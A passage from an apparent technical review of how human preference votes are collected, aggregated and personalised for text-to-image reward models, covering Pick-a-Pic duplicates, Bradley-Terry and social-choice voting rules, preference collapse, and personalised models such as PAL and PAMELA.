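Some of the repeated pairs may therefore be copies of a single vote. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found duplicates in datasets of human judgements about image captions, and nearly all the copies had the same ratings. If Pick-a-Pic contains similar copies, a small number of real second opinions could account for all its disagreements. For example, if two users disagree 29% of the time, about 2,400 second opinions would produce 701 disagreements, and the other 10,000 or so pairs would be copies. This is only a possible explanation, since copies would need different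 user labels to appear in *PAL*'s count.

The way Kirstain and colleagues split the data might explain the zeros. They chose 1,000 prompts for validation and testing, "ensuring that each prompt was created by a unique user". If this means that nobody else had typed those prompts, it is very unlikely that two users judged the same pair. Each repeated pair would then come from a single user, and the zeros would not measure agreement between people. But the phrase may only mean that the 1,000 prompts came from 1,000 different users, in which case other people could have typed them too.

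Researchers could use the published data to check whether repeated pairs are copied records or real agreement between users. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists identifiers for both images, the user and the ranking, along with the time of each record. A researcher could find every repeated pair and compare the users and times. Identical or nearly identical times would suggest copies, while votes made by different users days apart would make real agreement more likely.

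Whatever the explanation, these repeated pairs contain few conflicting labels from which a model could learn. The count doesn't show that a rubric caused the agreement, particularly since Pick-a-Pic asked users for their personal preference. To test a rubric's effect, a developer could show all annotators the same pairs twice, giving a random half the rubric and asking the other half which image they personally prefer. If *PAL* is right, people with the rubric should agree with each other more than people without it. Comparing how often people in each group repeat their own choices would show how much of that gain comes from greater care.

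### Publishing each annotator's answers

Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for legitimate differences between annotators, not errors such as misclicks. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that researchers first treated this variation as noise and then as a signal that could improve models, but should now preserve it for its own sake. They point out that major public preference datasets use a single annotator per example or combine several people's answers into one label.

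They recommend publishing every annotator's answers separately. The HelpSteer2 dataset at first included only average scores, but its makers later released the individual ones. Researchers can use these to look for the causes of disagreement and to train models that represent a range of preferences. They can also see whether a tie in the average comes from people who had no preference or from two groups with opposite preferences.

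An anonymous label that links each person's answers is useful even when nobody else has judged the same images. *Personalize at Test Time* used Pick-a-Pic's user labels to assemble individual histories, then set aside 50 pairs per user to test its predictions. If a person's earlier choices predict their later ones better than everyone's average does, that person's disagreement with the average is unlikely to be random error, though it may still reflect a repeated misunderstanding of the task.

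Linking answers also creates a privacy risk. Kirstain and colleagues obtained explicit consent and made user IDs anonymous, but an anonymous ID still connects all the prompts a person typed. If one prompt mentions a home town and another an unusual job, the two together might identify that person. Demographic details make identification easier, especially in small groups. A developer can reduce the risk by removing identifying prompts, publishing broad age bands instead of exact ages, or giving the full data only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Annotators should know before they start that their answers will remain linked.

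Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank acknowledge that preserving variation also takes more money and computing, and that separating it from error remains difficult in practice. Collecting several answers for every image is expensive, though publishing answers a developer already has is cheap. A developer can limit the expense by collecting several answers for only some of the images.

Indiana University describes a dataset called PR-AADB in which every participant judged the same 20 pairs of images, and usually another 80 or 160 pairs that nobody else saw. Participants could choose one image, or say that they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the images too different to compare. The shared pairs show how much people agree, and the others keep the dataset varied.

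If 50 people each judge 20 common pairs and 160 pairs that no one else sees, the developer collects 9,000 judgements, 1,000 of them on the common pairs. Having all 50 people judge all 8,020 pairs would require 401,000. Showing each person ten of the common pairs again a week later adds only 500 judgements and lets the developer measure how consistent people are with themselves.

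## Combining votes when people disagree

Even developers who keep every annotator's answers must combine them into something a generator can learn from, usually one score per image. Ban and colleagues, for example, pooled votes on images from more than 100 generators. When people disagree, the score depends on the rule for combining votes, which few developers choose deliberately.

### Warm, neutral and cool pandas

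Suppose 100 people see three versions of the same panda picture, one each in warm, neutral and cool colours. Forty people rank them warm, neutral, cool. Another 40 rank them cool, neutral, warm. The remaining 20 put neutral first, and half of them prefer warm to cool.

Neutral beats warm by 60 to 40, because everyone who likes cool or neutral best prefers neutral to warm. It beats cool by the same margin, and warm and cool tie. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, neutral scores 0.41 and the other two score 0. These scores reproduce all three results exactly, so a developer who checked the model's fit to the votes would find no problem. But only one person in five likes neutral best, while two in five like warm best and two in five like cool best.

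Neutral could still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last. Suppose people get a satisfaction of 1 from their favourite, 0 from their last choice and v from the one in between. The average satisfaction is 0.2 + 0.8v for neutral and 0.4 + 0.1v for warm or cool, so which is better depends on v, even though the votes stay the same. If v is 0.5, neutral averages 0.60 and the other two average 0.45. If v is 0.1, because people who want warm colours find neutral ones nearly as bad as cool ones, neutral averages 0.28 and the other two average 0.41.

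A very different crowd could also produce these votes. In the second crowd below, 60 people put neutral first, 40 put it last, and both groups split evenly between warm and cool.

| | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral against warm | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Neutral against cool | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Warm against cool | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| People who rank neutral first | 20 | 60 |
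| People who rank neutral last | 0 | 40 |

Neutral is a compromise in the first crowd, but in the second it is the majority's favourite and the minority's least favourite. Full rankings would distinguish the two crowds, but pooled votes on pairs would not, however many were collected. This is a reason to keep rankings whole, whereas ImageReward and HPSv2 split them into pairs.

### How a small majority becomes every output

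Warm and cool images disappear when a developer trains a generator to score as highly as possible; the score alone does not remove them. Take the earlier vote in which 60 people prefer the moody panda and 40 prefer the one with flasks. The moody panda's score is 0.41 higher, so a generator that makes it with probability p scores 0.41p higher on average than one that never makes it. The average is highest when p is 1, which means always making the moody panda. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a 51 to 49 vote would have the same result. Likewise, a generator trained on the scores for the three colour versions would make only neutral pandas.

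Developers usually restrain this training with a penalty for moving away from the original generator. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two generators produce every output equally often and grows as they differ. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible generator makes output y with a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(score of y / β)

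For the two pandas, training therefore multiplies the original odds of a moody panda by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the generator makes the moody panda after training, depending on how often it did so before.

| Penalty weight β | Originally 5% moody | Originally 50% moody | Originally 95% moody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 98% | 99.9% |
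| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The output matches the 60 to 40 vote only when β is 1 and the original generator made both pandas equally often. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's preference, while a stronger one mostly preserves the original generator's mix of images, whichever group that favors. A generator that never made flasks before training will not make them afterwards.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse". Better data alone would not prevent it, because their argument already assumes that the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly and that training finds the best possible solution. They also found the conditions for it in two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. When they compared two answers from the same model, the original model often made one almost infinitely more likely than the other, though the reward model's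 preferences were more even. They suspect this happens because the answers differ in length, and longer texts are less probable. That explanation would not apply to images of a fixed size, so someone would have to measure how unevenly image generators assign probability.

To fix the problem, they replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model produces y. The optimal model then produces each output with probability proportional to exp(score), which gives 60% moody pandas however often the original generator produced them. The plain version of the bonus also rewarded nonsense, and OPT's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Limiting the bonus to answers that were reasonably likely under the original model avoided this. The limited version reduced the mismatch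 between the model's outputs and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

A method that matches the score can still produce images in different proportions from people's favourites. For the three colour versions, it would make neutral pandas 43% of the time and warm and cool ones 29% each, although only 20% of the first crowd likes neutral best.

### The voting rule inside Bradley-Terry

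In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the person's identity and which instructions they followed. They proved that when developers fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's votes, the model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. They define an option's Borda count as the average share of votes it wins against the available options. Neutral wins an average of 60% against its two rivals, while warm and cool each win 45%.

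The result holds because the fitting process adjusts each image's score until its predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. An image with more wins therefore gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model that can give any image any score. Real data don't meet these assumptions. Pick-a-Pic, for instance, kept each winning image on screen for the next comparison, so its pairs were not chosen uniformly at random.

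A Borda count depends on which other images are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds a blurred copy of the panda with flasks. The 60 people who like the moody panda rank it first, then the sharp panda with flasks, then the blurred copy. The other 40 rank the sharp panda first, the copy second and the moody panda last. The moody panda still wins 60% of votes against each rival. The sharp panda wins 40% against the moody one and 100% against the blurred copy, an average of 70%. It now has the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that it would beat the moody panda 58% of the time, although it wins only 40% of those votes.

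So pooling does not always favour the majority, and a developer can change the winner by adding a bad image that nobody puts first. Giving some comparisons less weight can help. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that researchers have found a way to protect the result from such clones by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators can have a reason to lie. If the 60 fans of the moody panda claimed to prefer the blurred copy to the sharp one, the sharp copy would win only 40% of the votes against each rival, and the moody panda would come first again. An organised group might know enough to do this, though individual annotators rarely do.

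### Preferences that a score can reverse

Other voting rules might avoid some of these problems. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested the Bradley-Terry method against two basic requirements from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting:

- Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
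- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to express it, the combined ranking is that one.

The scores in the blurred panda example fail the second requirement. Majorities prefer the moody panda to the sharp one with flasks, and the sharp one to its blurred copy, but the sharp one gets the highest score. The Borda count does satisfy Pareto optimality when a model can give any image any score.

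Ge and colleagues proved that both requirements can fail when the score is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a fixed list of image features. Even if everyone ranks all the options and each person's ranking comes from their own set of weights, the pooled weights can reverse a unanimous preference. The same is true of a broad family of similar fitting methods.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses two options with almost identical features. Everyone prefers the same one, but their scores are so close that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the total penalty. Fitting can therefore produce this mistake when it slightly improves the fit elsewhere. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. It applies most directly to reward models in which developers train only the last layer, whereas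 the makers of PickScore adjusted the whole network.

Ge and colleagues propose a replacement based on the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many rivals it beats in majority votes. Their version produces only rankings that a linear model can express, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violated the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry on artificial and real data.

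Neither would change the result for the three colour versions, because neutral beats each of its rivals by a majority. Counting only first choices would leave warm and cool tied for first, but a developer would need to know each person's favourite. If the generator makes only the winning version, any of these rules leaves out most of the crowd's favourites.

### When a small group cares a great deal

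Votes on pairs also show little about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on their votes would make the chatbot mention the grants less, which would barely help the majority but could seriously harm poorer students. The paper proves that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes.

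Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest average satisfaction that any model could achieve, divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people could have been twice as satisfied. They assume that satisfaction lies between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry formula of their own:

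P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (satisfaction with A − satisfaction with B)))

The number s measures how reliably people pick what they like better. When s is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 will pick A 99.3% of the time.

An example based on their proof uses many images for one prompt, one of them murky and the rest polished. Of 100 people, 20 value the murky image at 1 and the others at 0. The other 80 value every polished image at 0.1 and the murky one at 0. Their preference is weak, so with s at 5 they pick a polished image over the murky one only 62% of the time. The murky image then wins about half of all its votes (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.501). Votes between polished images also split evenly, so nobody could pick out the murky image from such data, although it gives an average satisfaction of 0.20 and each of the others gives 0.08.

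In general, when each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

This limit is 1.08 when s is 1 and 2.53 when s is 5. It grows with s because people who always pick the option they like better, even if only slightly, don't reveal how strongly they prefer it. A Borda count can do worse than this limit, but never worse than its square, which is 6.4 when s is 5. With a KL constraint, standard training can do far worse than that, particularly if annotators compare some pairs much more often than others.

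Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It searches for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat, on average, in a vote. The limit concerns average satisfaction, so reaching it does not ensure variety. With no KL restriction, Nash learning would also make only neutral pandas, and only moody ones after the 60 to 40 vote. It mixes outputs when majorities are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

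### Decisive scores for divided pairs

A reward model might still be useful if it gave smaller score gaps when people disagreed, since a developer could then treat those pairs differently. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether reward models do this, using chatbot answers from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the disagreements its researchers examined in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. They trained some reward models on the majority label and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset.

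The models often favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. One model, trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, predicted ratings for the two answers that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong but opposite preferences, and only 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing at identifying pairs that divided people, scoring between 0.44 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was true whether they were trained on all the votes or only the majority's. In principle, training on all the votes should help, because a 60 to 40 split calls for only a small gap between the two responses' scores. Language models acting as judges also failed to separate divided pairs from the rest. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner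 in 73.8% of divided pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed.

These results come from text, and researchers would need image pairs with several votes each to repeat the test on images. The results suggest that developers should not treat a large score gap as a sign of consensus.

### Alternatives and their costs

If several people have judged each pair, the easiest change is to keep the vote shares. *TIT-Score* (2025), an image benchmark based on long prompts, had 15 trained annotators compare images but reduced their votes to a win, a loss or a tie. Ten votes were enough for a win, so a 10 to 5 split counted the same as 15 to 0. Where only one image can win, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, suggest following the example of courts, which issue one ruling but record dissents. Keeping vote shares does not prevent collapse, however, since a generator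 trained on exact shares for the three pandas would still make only neutral ones.

A second option is to predict a score with its spread, as HPSv3 does. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. One predicts a bell curve of scores for each output, and the other predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, so it can show two separate peaks. They tested both on chatbot data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of attempts to trick it. The version with separate probabilities did so in 32.1% of attempts when the researchers compared answers by average score, but in 13.4% when they used the low end of each answer's predicted range. With the low-end method, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

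That caution is useful for safety but would make images blander. Judging pictures by the low end of their range favours those that nobody hates, such as the neutral panda. Simple votes also give little information about the spread. For the three pandas, giving the neutral one no spread fits the votes exactly as well as giving it the same spread as the others, provided the developer adjusts its average. *Diverging Preferences* got better results by also using whether annotators said their preference was slight or strong. Its models with a spread scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at picking out divided pairs, and the best bell-curve version predicted individual preferences as accurately as an ordinary model.

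A third option is to protect the group that fares worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first groups users by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best explains that user's votes, retraining each model on its own users' votes, and repeating. It then trains a language model to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is currently worst off. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70.4% to 42.0%. On data from the same two groups, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's, compared with 56.0% and 52.0% for a model trained with a single reward on evenly split data.

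Under this rule, the model would generate each of the three panda versions a third of the time if people value their second choice less than half as much as their favourite, and only neutral pandas if they value it more than that. Group size makes no difference, so a group of two people with an unusual taste would count as much as a group of 60. The developer must also decide how many groups there are and collect enough votes from each user to assign them to one.

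A fourth option is to train several reward models that together reproduce the split in people's votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of models "pairwise calibrated" if the weighted share that scores each output higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For a 60 to 40 vote, models with 60% of the total weight should score the winner higher. The method trains the first model on the vote shares and each later model on the error left by the earlier ones. It needs no information about who cast each vote. A developer can then train a generator on each model and either show users one image from each or pick a generator at random for each request.

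On four text datasets, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that picks one winner per pair. This is a fairly weak test, because a Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% share. The advantage of a set is that each model in it represents a consistent taste that a generator can be trained to follow. The method needs several annotators per pair and an extra training run for each reward model and each generator. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes cannot show how many people like each output best. A perfectly calibrated set could therefore represent either of the two crowds above, and a generator chosen at random from it might make neutral pandas 20% of the time or 60%.

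The table compares what these options would do for the first crowd, assuming the developer somehow knows its full rankings.

| What the generator makes | Chance of getting one's favourite | Chance of getting one's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only neutral | 20% | 0% |
| Only warm | 40% | 50% |
| 43% neutral, 29% warm, 29% cool (matches the scores) | 31% | 29% |
| A third of each (protects the worst-off group) | 33% | 33% |
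| 20% neutral, 40% warm, 40% cool (matches first choices) | 36% | 40% |
| One of each, for the user to choose from | 100% | 0% |

Mixing outputs at random gives more people their favourite than showing only neutral does, but it also gives many people the version they like least. Showing all three avoids this but takes three times as much computation. If the developer can show only one image and people strongly dislike their last choice, neutral may be the best option.

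### Where averaging does little harm

Defenders of a single score can reply that people mostly agree, and a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues partly supports them. It shows that a pooled score ranks options by average satisfaction if people's departures from the average are independent from one option to the next and follow the same pattern for each. Departures caused by careless clicks and passing moods may come close to meeting these conditions, but preferences for the warm and cool pandas do not, because people who especially like one tend to dislike the other.

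The reply is therefore strongest for errors such as a third arm, and stronger for faces than for abstract art, where Leder and colleagues found that taste was mostly private. But even 95 to 5 votes can repeatedly go against the same people. If 100 prompts all produce that split and different people dissent each time, each person is outvoted about five times. If the same five people always dissent, they are outvoted on all 100. The pooled scores are identical in both cases, so a developer can tell them apart only by linking each person's votes across prompts.

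Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended Nash learning to give different groups different mixes of outputs. They proved that the loss nearly disappears for any group whose members share a favourite, even if the whole population is divided. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. With ordinary Nash learning, the best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 28% more satisfaction than it got, compared with 8% more with their method. Groups can overlap, but the developer has to choose them in advance and know which ones each user belongs to.

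## Modelling people who differ: group and personal reward models

A personalised reward model learns each user's preferences from their votes, so a developer doesn't need to sort people into groups. It can give the same picture of a panda a high score for one user and a low score for another. Most people vote only a few dozen times, which is far too little data to train a separate network for each of them. Most methods therefore share nearly all of the model's parameters between users and learn only a few numbers for each person.

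### Ideal points and prototypes

*PAL* builds on the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950 and which political scientists use to describe how legislators vote. Each image is a point in a space where similar images lie close together. Each user has an ideal point in the same space and prefers images that lie closer to it.

The method does not learn every ideal point separately. It learns K prototypes, p_1 to p_K, which represent tastes that many users share, and makes user u's ideal point a weighted mix of them:

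a_u = w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + … + w_K × p_K

The weights belong to the user, cannot be negative and add up to 1. A neural network, f, places images and ideal points in the space. The chance that the user picks image A over image B is

P(u picks A over B) = h(‖f(B) − f(a_u)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_u)‖²)

Here ‖…‖² is a squared distance, and h is a function that turns a positive difference into a probability above one half. If h is the Bradley-Terry curve, each user has their own Bradley-Terry model.

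Suppose the space has only two dimensions, moody lighting and laboratory equipment. One prototype, (1, 0), represents a preference for moody lighting alone, and the other, (0, 1), represents a preference for equipment alone. Panda A is at (0.9, 0.1) and panda B is at (0.2, 0.8). Ana has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two prototypes, so her ideal point is (0.7, 0.3). The squared distance from that point is 0.08 to panda A and 0.50 to panda B, which gives her a 60% chance of picking A. Cara has the opposite weights and a 33% chance of picking A.

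Nobody tells the model what the prototypes are. Training finds them as follows:

1. Start with random prototypes and random weights for each user.
2. Draw a random batch of votes from different users.
3. For each vote, mix the prototypes with that voter's weights to get an ideal point.
4. Measure how far both images are from it, and add a penalty that grows as the rejected image gets closer than the chosen one.
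5. Adjust the network, the prototypes and the voters' weights to reduce the total penalty, then repeat with a new batch.

For a new user, the developer freezes the network and the prototypes and learns only the K weights. With two prototypes, there is just one number to learn, because the weights add up to 1. Before the person has voted, the model can use the average of everyone else's weights.

A second version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since someone may like dark portraits but bright pictures of food. *PAL* recommends this version as the default.

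The paper also proves how many votes each person must give in a simplified model where f is linear. If the number of users is at least on the order of D², where D is the count of numbers that describe each image, the votes needed per person grow with K and not with D. For a D of 1,000, this means about a million users, although the proof leaves out constants that could change this figure a lot. The limit on the model's extra error is proportional to √(K/m), where m is the number of votes per person, so halving it takes four times as many votes from each person. The theorem explains why sharing prototypes saves votes, but a developer can't use it to decide how many to collect.

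### How much of PAL's accuracy is personal

The most impressive image result in *PAL* comes from artificially tinted images. The researchers divided Pick-a-Pic users into two groups and assigned one a taste for cool colours and the other for warm ones. They kept each person's real votes and tinted images to fit, giving either the winner a tint the voter was supposed to like or the loser a tint the voter was supposed to dislike. When every pair had a tint, the model with prototypes correctly predicted 95.2% of votes, compared with 75.4% for a single-preference model.

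The method can therefore identify two opposed tastes when they produce an obvious pattern in the data. But given a user's group, a model can predict the user's choice from the tint alone. The researchers assigned the colour preferences to users, who never expressed them, and every user in the test also appeared in the training data.

On real votes from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, the method scored 70.5% and PickScore 68.0%, using test pairs that did not overlap with PickScore's training data. None of this gain came from personalisation, because the researchers set K, the number of prototypes, to 1, which gives everybody the same ideal point. They did this because they believed that rubrics had made the votes too uniform. Some of the gain came from newer training data, since the method scored 70.0% when trained on the same data as PickScore. The result is still useful to developers with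 small budgets, because the method trained only 6.3 million parameters on top of a frozen CLIP network, while PickScore's training adjusted 986 million.

The evidence on new users comes from summaries of Reddit posts, with preferred length standing in for taste. Ten annotators supplied the training data, and most of them supposedly preferred long summaries while the rest preferred short ones. The researchers then took 31 other people, randomly assigned 70% of them to "long" and the rest to "short", and relabelled their votes to match. After ten votes from each new person, the best model correctly predicted 91.6% of that person's remaining votes, compared with about 55% for an earlier personalised method that treats all new users alike. Ten votes were therefore enough to choose between two tastes that were already in the training data and could be told apart by word count, but taste in pictures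 is probably more complex.

If K, the number of prototypes, is too small, the model still averages different groups together. In a simulation with three groups of users, a single prototype ended up in the middle of all three. With two prototypes, one settled near a real group and the other fell between the remaining two. Using more prototypes avoids this but requires more votes from each new user.

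### PAMELA's predictions

Maerten and colleagues recorded people's own tastes instead of assigning them. They generated PAMELA's images with FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, 1,977 in artistic styles and 3,100 photographic. Annotators gave about 70,000 ratings on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", considering how beautiful each image was and how much they liked it.

The model uses frozen networks to convert the image, its prompt and written descriptions of the image and the user into lists of numbers. It also learns a list for each user, to capture tastes that age or gender can't explain. A small network then combines all of these lists into a predicted rating.

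A new user has no such list, so the researchers build one from 15 images the person has rated. They average the images' representations, giving more weight to higher-rated images, then find the five known users with the most similar averages and blend their lists.

| Test | PAMELA's model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New users, all pairs | 66.3% | 64.3% for HPSv3 |
| Known users, pairs on which users conflict | 61.4% | 50% for any shared score |
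| New users, pairs on which users conflict | 55.2% | 50% for any shared score |

Pairs on which users disagree are the better test. If Ana prefers panda A and Cara prefers panda B, a shared score matches only one of them. The personal model did better than a shared score on these pairs, but for new users it got only about five more answers right per 100.

The two-point lead over HPSv3 is weaker evidence. Maerten and colleagues used HPSv3 without further training, whereas their own model had trained on ratings of images from the same two generators as the test images. The test covered only 27 new users, and the researchers reported the best result from several settings they had tried on that test. With five rated images per person, their model scored no better than HPSv3, and with ten it scored between 63.8% and 64.7%.

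Another of their experiments suggests that the personal lists did not cause the lead. Averaged over PAMELA and two older datasets, the full model ranked 70.6% of new users' pairs correctly, while a version without individual lists reached 71.9%. Guessing whom a new person resembles therefore made the predictions slightly worse. The lists did improve predictions for known users, whose lists were based on many more ratings.

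Some of the remaining errors are on pairs that the user rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out these pairs, accuracy rose to nearly 80%, but HPSv3 improved almost as much.

### Pictures made for one person

Maerten and colleagues also used their model to make images. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 generated an image from each, and the reward model picked the image it predicted a particular user would like best. The language model then varied the chosen image's prompt, for up to five rounds. The researchers did this for six people from the training data and 18 prompts, then collected 7,650 comparisons without telling participants how the images had been made. For comparison, they optimised images for HPSv3 and for Q-Align, another automatic quality score. The table shows win rates predicted from the Elo-scale ratings.

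| Image | Rating | Predicted win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1,065 | 57% |
| Optimised for another participant | 1,038 | 53% |
| Original | 1,016 | 50% |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised for Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Images made for the person judging them gained 49 points over the originals, while images made for someone else gained 22, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on the individual. A person's own version should beat one made for another participant about 54% of the time. The effect is small, but people noticed it without knowing which image was theirs.

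The process sometimes changed what the user had asked for. One prompt described raw concrete walls with fig plants. In two separate runs for the same user, the language model moved the scene to a city street, although it had been instructed to keep the content the same. The similar results suggest that the reward model had a stable estimate of this user's taste, but they would not suit someone who wanted a picture of a wall.

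### Several criteria are not several people

MPS, the reward model by Zhang and colleagues, scores images on three specific criteria, including aesthetics, as well as on overall quality. Each score leaves out words in the prompt that have little to do with its criterion. The aesthetics score, for example, is based mainly on words related to light, colour, tone or style. Having several scores doesn't make MPS pluralistic, because each one depends on the prompt, the image and the criterion, but not on the viewer.

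Zhang and colleagues also collected their data in a way that favoured a common standard. They disqualified applicants whose trial answers often differed from the majority's, then averaged the answers of those who remained. Inspectors checked a fifth of the data, and annotators had to relabel it where their answers differed significantly from the inspectors'. If Ana finds dark lighting beautiful and Cara finds it gloomy, MPS still gives panda A one aesthetics score for both.

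MPS correctly predicted about 84% to 85% of judgements on the three specific criteria but only 74.2% of overall judgements. This may be because people agree more about how an image rates on each criterion than about how much each criterion matters, as in the earlier example of two sets of rubric weights, though there could be other reasons.

### Learning a user's weights at test time

*Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, keeps the idea of shared criteria but gives each person their own weights. It starts with about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods. A model that can read images marked which attributes were present in 50,000 pictures, and another network compressed these answers into 50 dimensions. A third network learned to score any image on each dimension. The reward for user u is

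r_u(image) = λ_1 × s_1 + λ_2 × s_2 + … + λ_50 × s_50

The scores s are the same for all users, but each user has their own weights λ. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to a user's past choices gives that user's weights. Each weight is the sum of a population average and a personal deviation, and a penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices are evidence for a larger one. A user with few recorded choices therefore gets weights close to the population average.

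For the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices and shared weights predicted 69.5%. Both versions were tested on the same people and images, so this is much better evidence for personalisation than *PAL*'s lead over PickScore. The gain was at least 5.5 points even for the 66 users with only 11 to 20 training pairs.

The gain could be smaller in ordinary use. The paper doesn't describe holding out whole prompts, and Pick-a-Pic's winning images stayed on screen, so the same image could appear in both the training and test pairs. A model could then do well partly by recognising a picture the user had already chosen. Testing it only on prompts absent from that user's training data would rule this out.

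Good predictions also don't guarantee that the weights describe what a person cares about. In a test with invented users and five criteria, the method predicted about 90% of choices but often recovered the weights only roughly. For one user, it gave PickScore a weight of 0.44 when the true weight was 0.22. A developer who shows people their weights should present the weights as guesses that people can correct.

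The method personalises an image by repeatedly adjusting the generator's starting noise to raise the image's personal score, without changing the generator itself. The resulting images beat Stable Diffusion 3.5's ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons, compared with 55.7% for adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt. GPT-5.5 made all these judgements, using taste profiles it had written from ten of each user's past choices. The users did not judge the images themselves, so the 63.0% is not comparable with the 57% from Maerten and colleagues' participants.

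### Users unlike any prototype

Suppose Eli wants both moody lighting and flasks, so his ideal point in the earlier example is (1, 1). Panda D has both and is at (1, 1), so Eli would choose it over pandas A and B. The model with two prototypes can't predict this, because the weight on the moody prototype must be more than 0.77 to rank D above B but less than 0.39 to rank D above A. More votes from Eli would not help, because no mix of the two prototypes matches his taste.

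*PAL* acknowledges that it will fail for such users and suggests adding prototypes as new people arrive. PAMELA's model has a similar weakness, since it builds each new user from five known ones. The weights in *Personalize at Test Time* are less constrained, so Eli could have high weights for both lighting and equipment if the 50 dimensions include them. But a positive weight on darkness means that darker is always better, whereas an ideal point can represent someone who likes dim lighting but not a black picture.

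*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a model that writes criteria for each user from a few of their past choices, then applies those criteria to a new pair of images. It needs no fixed list of tastes and no further training for each user. The model could infer from Eli's choices that he likes cluttered, shadowy rooms, even if no researcher had thought of that category. It could also generate a convincing reason for choices he made on other grounds.

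### How evenly a model serves its annotators

A reward model can have good average accuracy and still predict some people's votes badly. Suppose 60 people like the moody panda and 40 like the flasks. One model correctly predicts 66% of the votes in each group. Another predicts 80% in the first group and 45% in the second. Both average 66%, but the second model does worse than chance for the people who like the flasks.

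*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts measures of income inequality to detect this. The simplest is the gap between the best-served and worst-served user, which is 35 points for the second model. The Kuznets ratio divides the accuracy for the best-served fifth of users by the accuracy for the worst-served fifth, giving 80/45, or 1.8. The Gini coefficient uses the differences in accuracy between all pairs of users and is 0 when accuracy is equal. The Atkinson index can focus on the worst-served user. In its most extreme form, it is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest accuracy to the average, or 0.32 here.

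They applied these measures to PickScore and to CLIP, the network that Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore from. The table covers people who cast more than 20 test votes and had also contributed to PickScore's training data.

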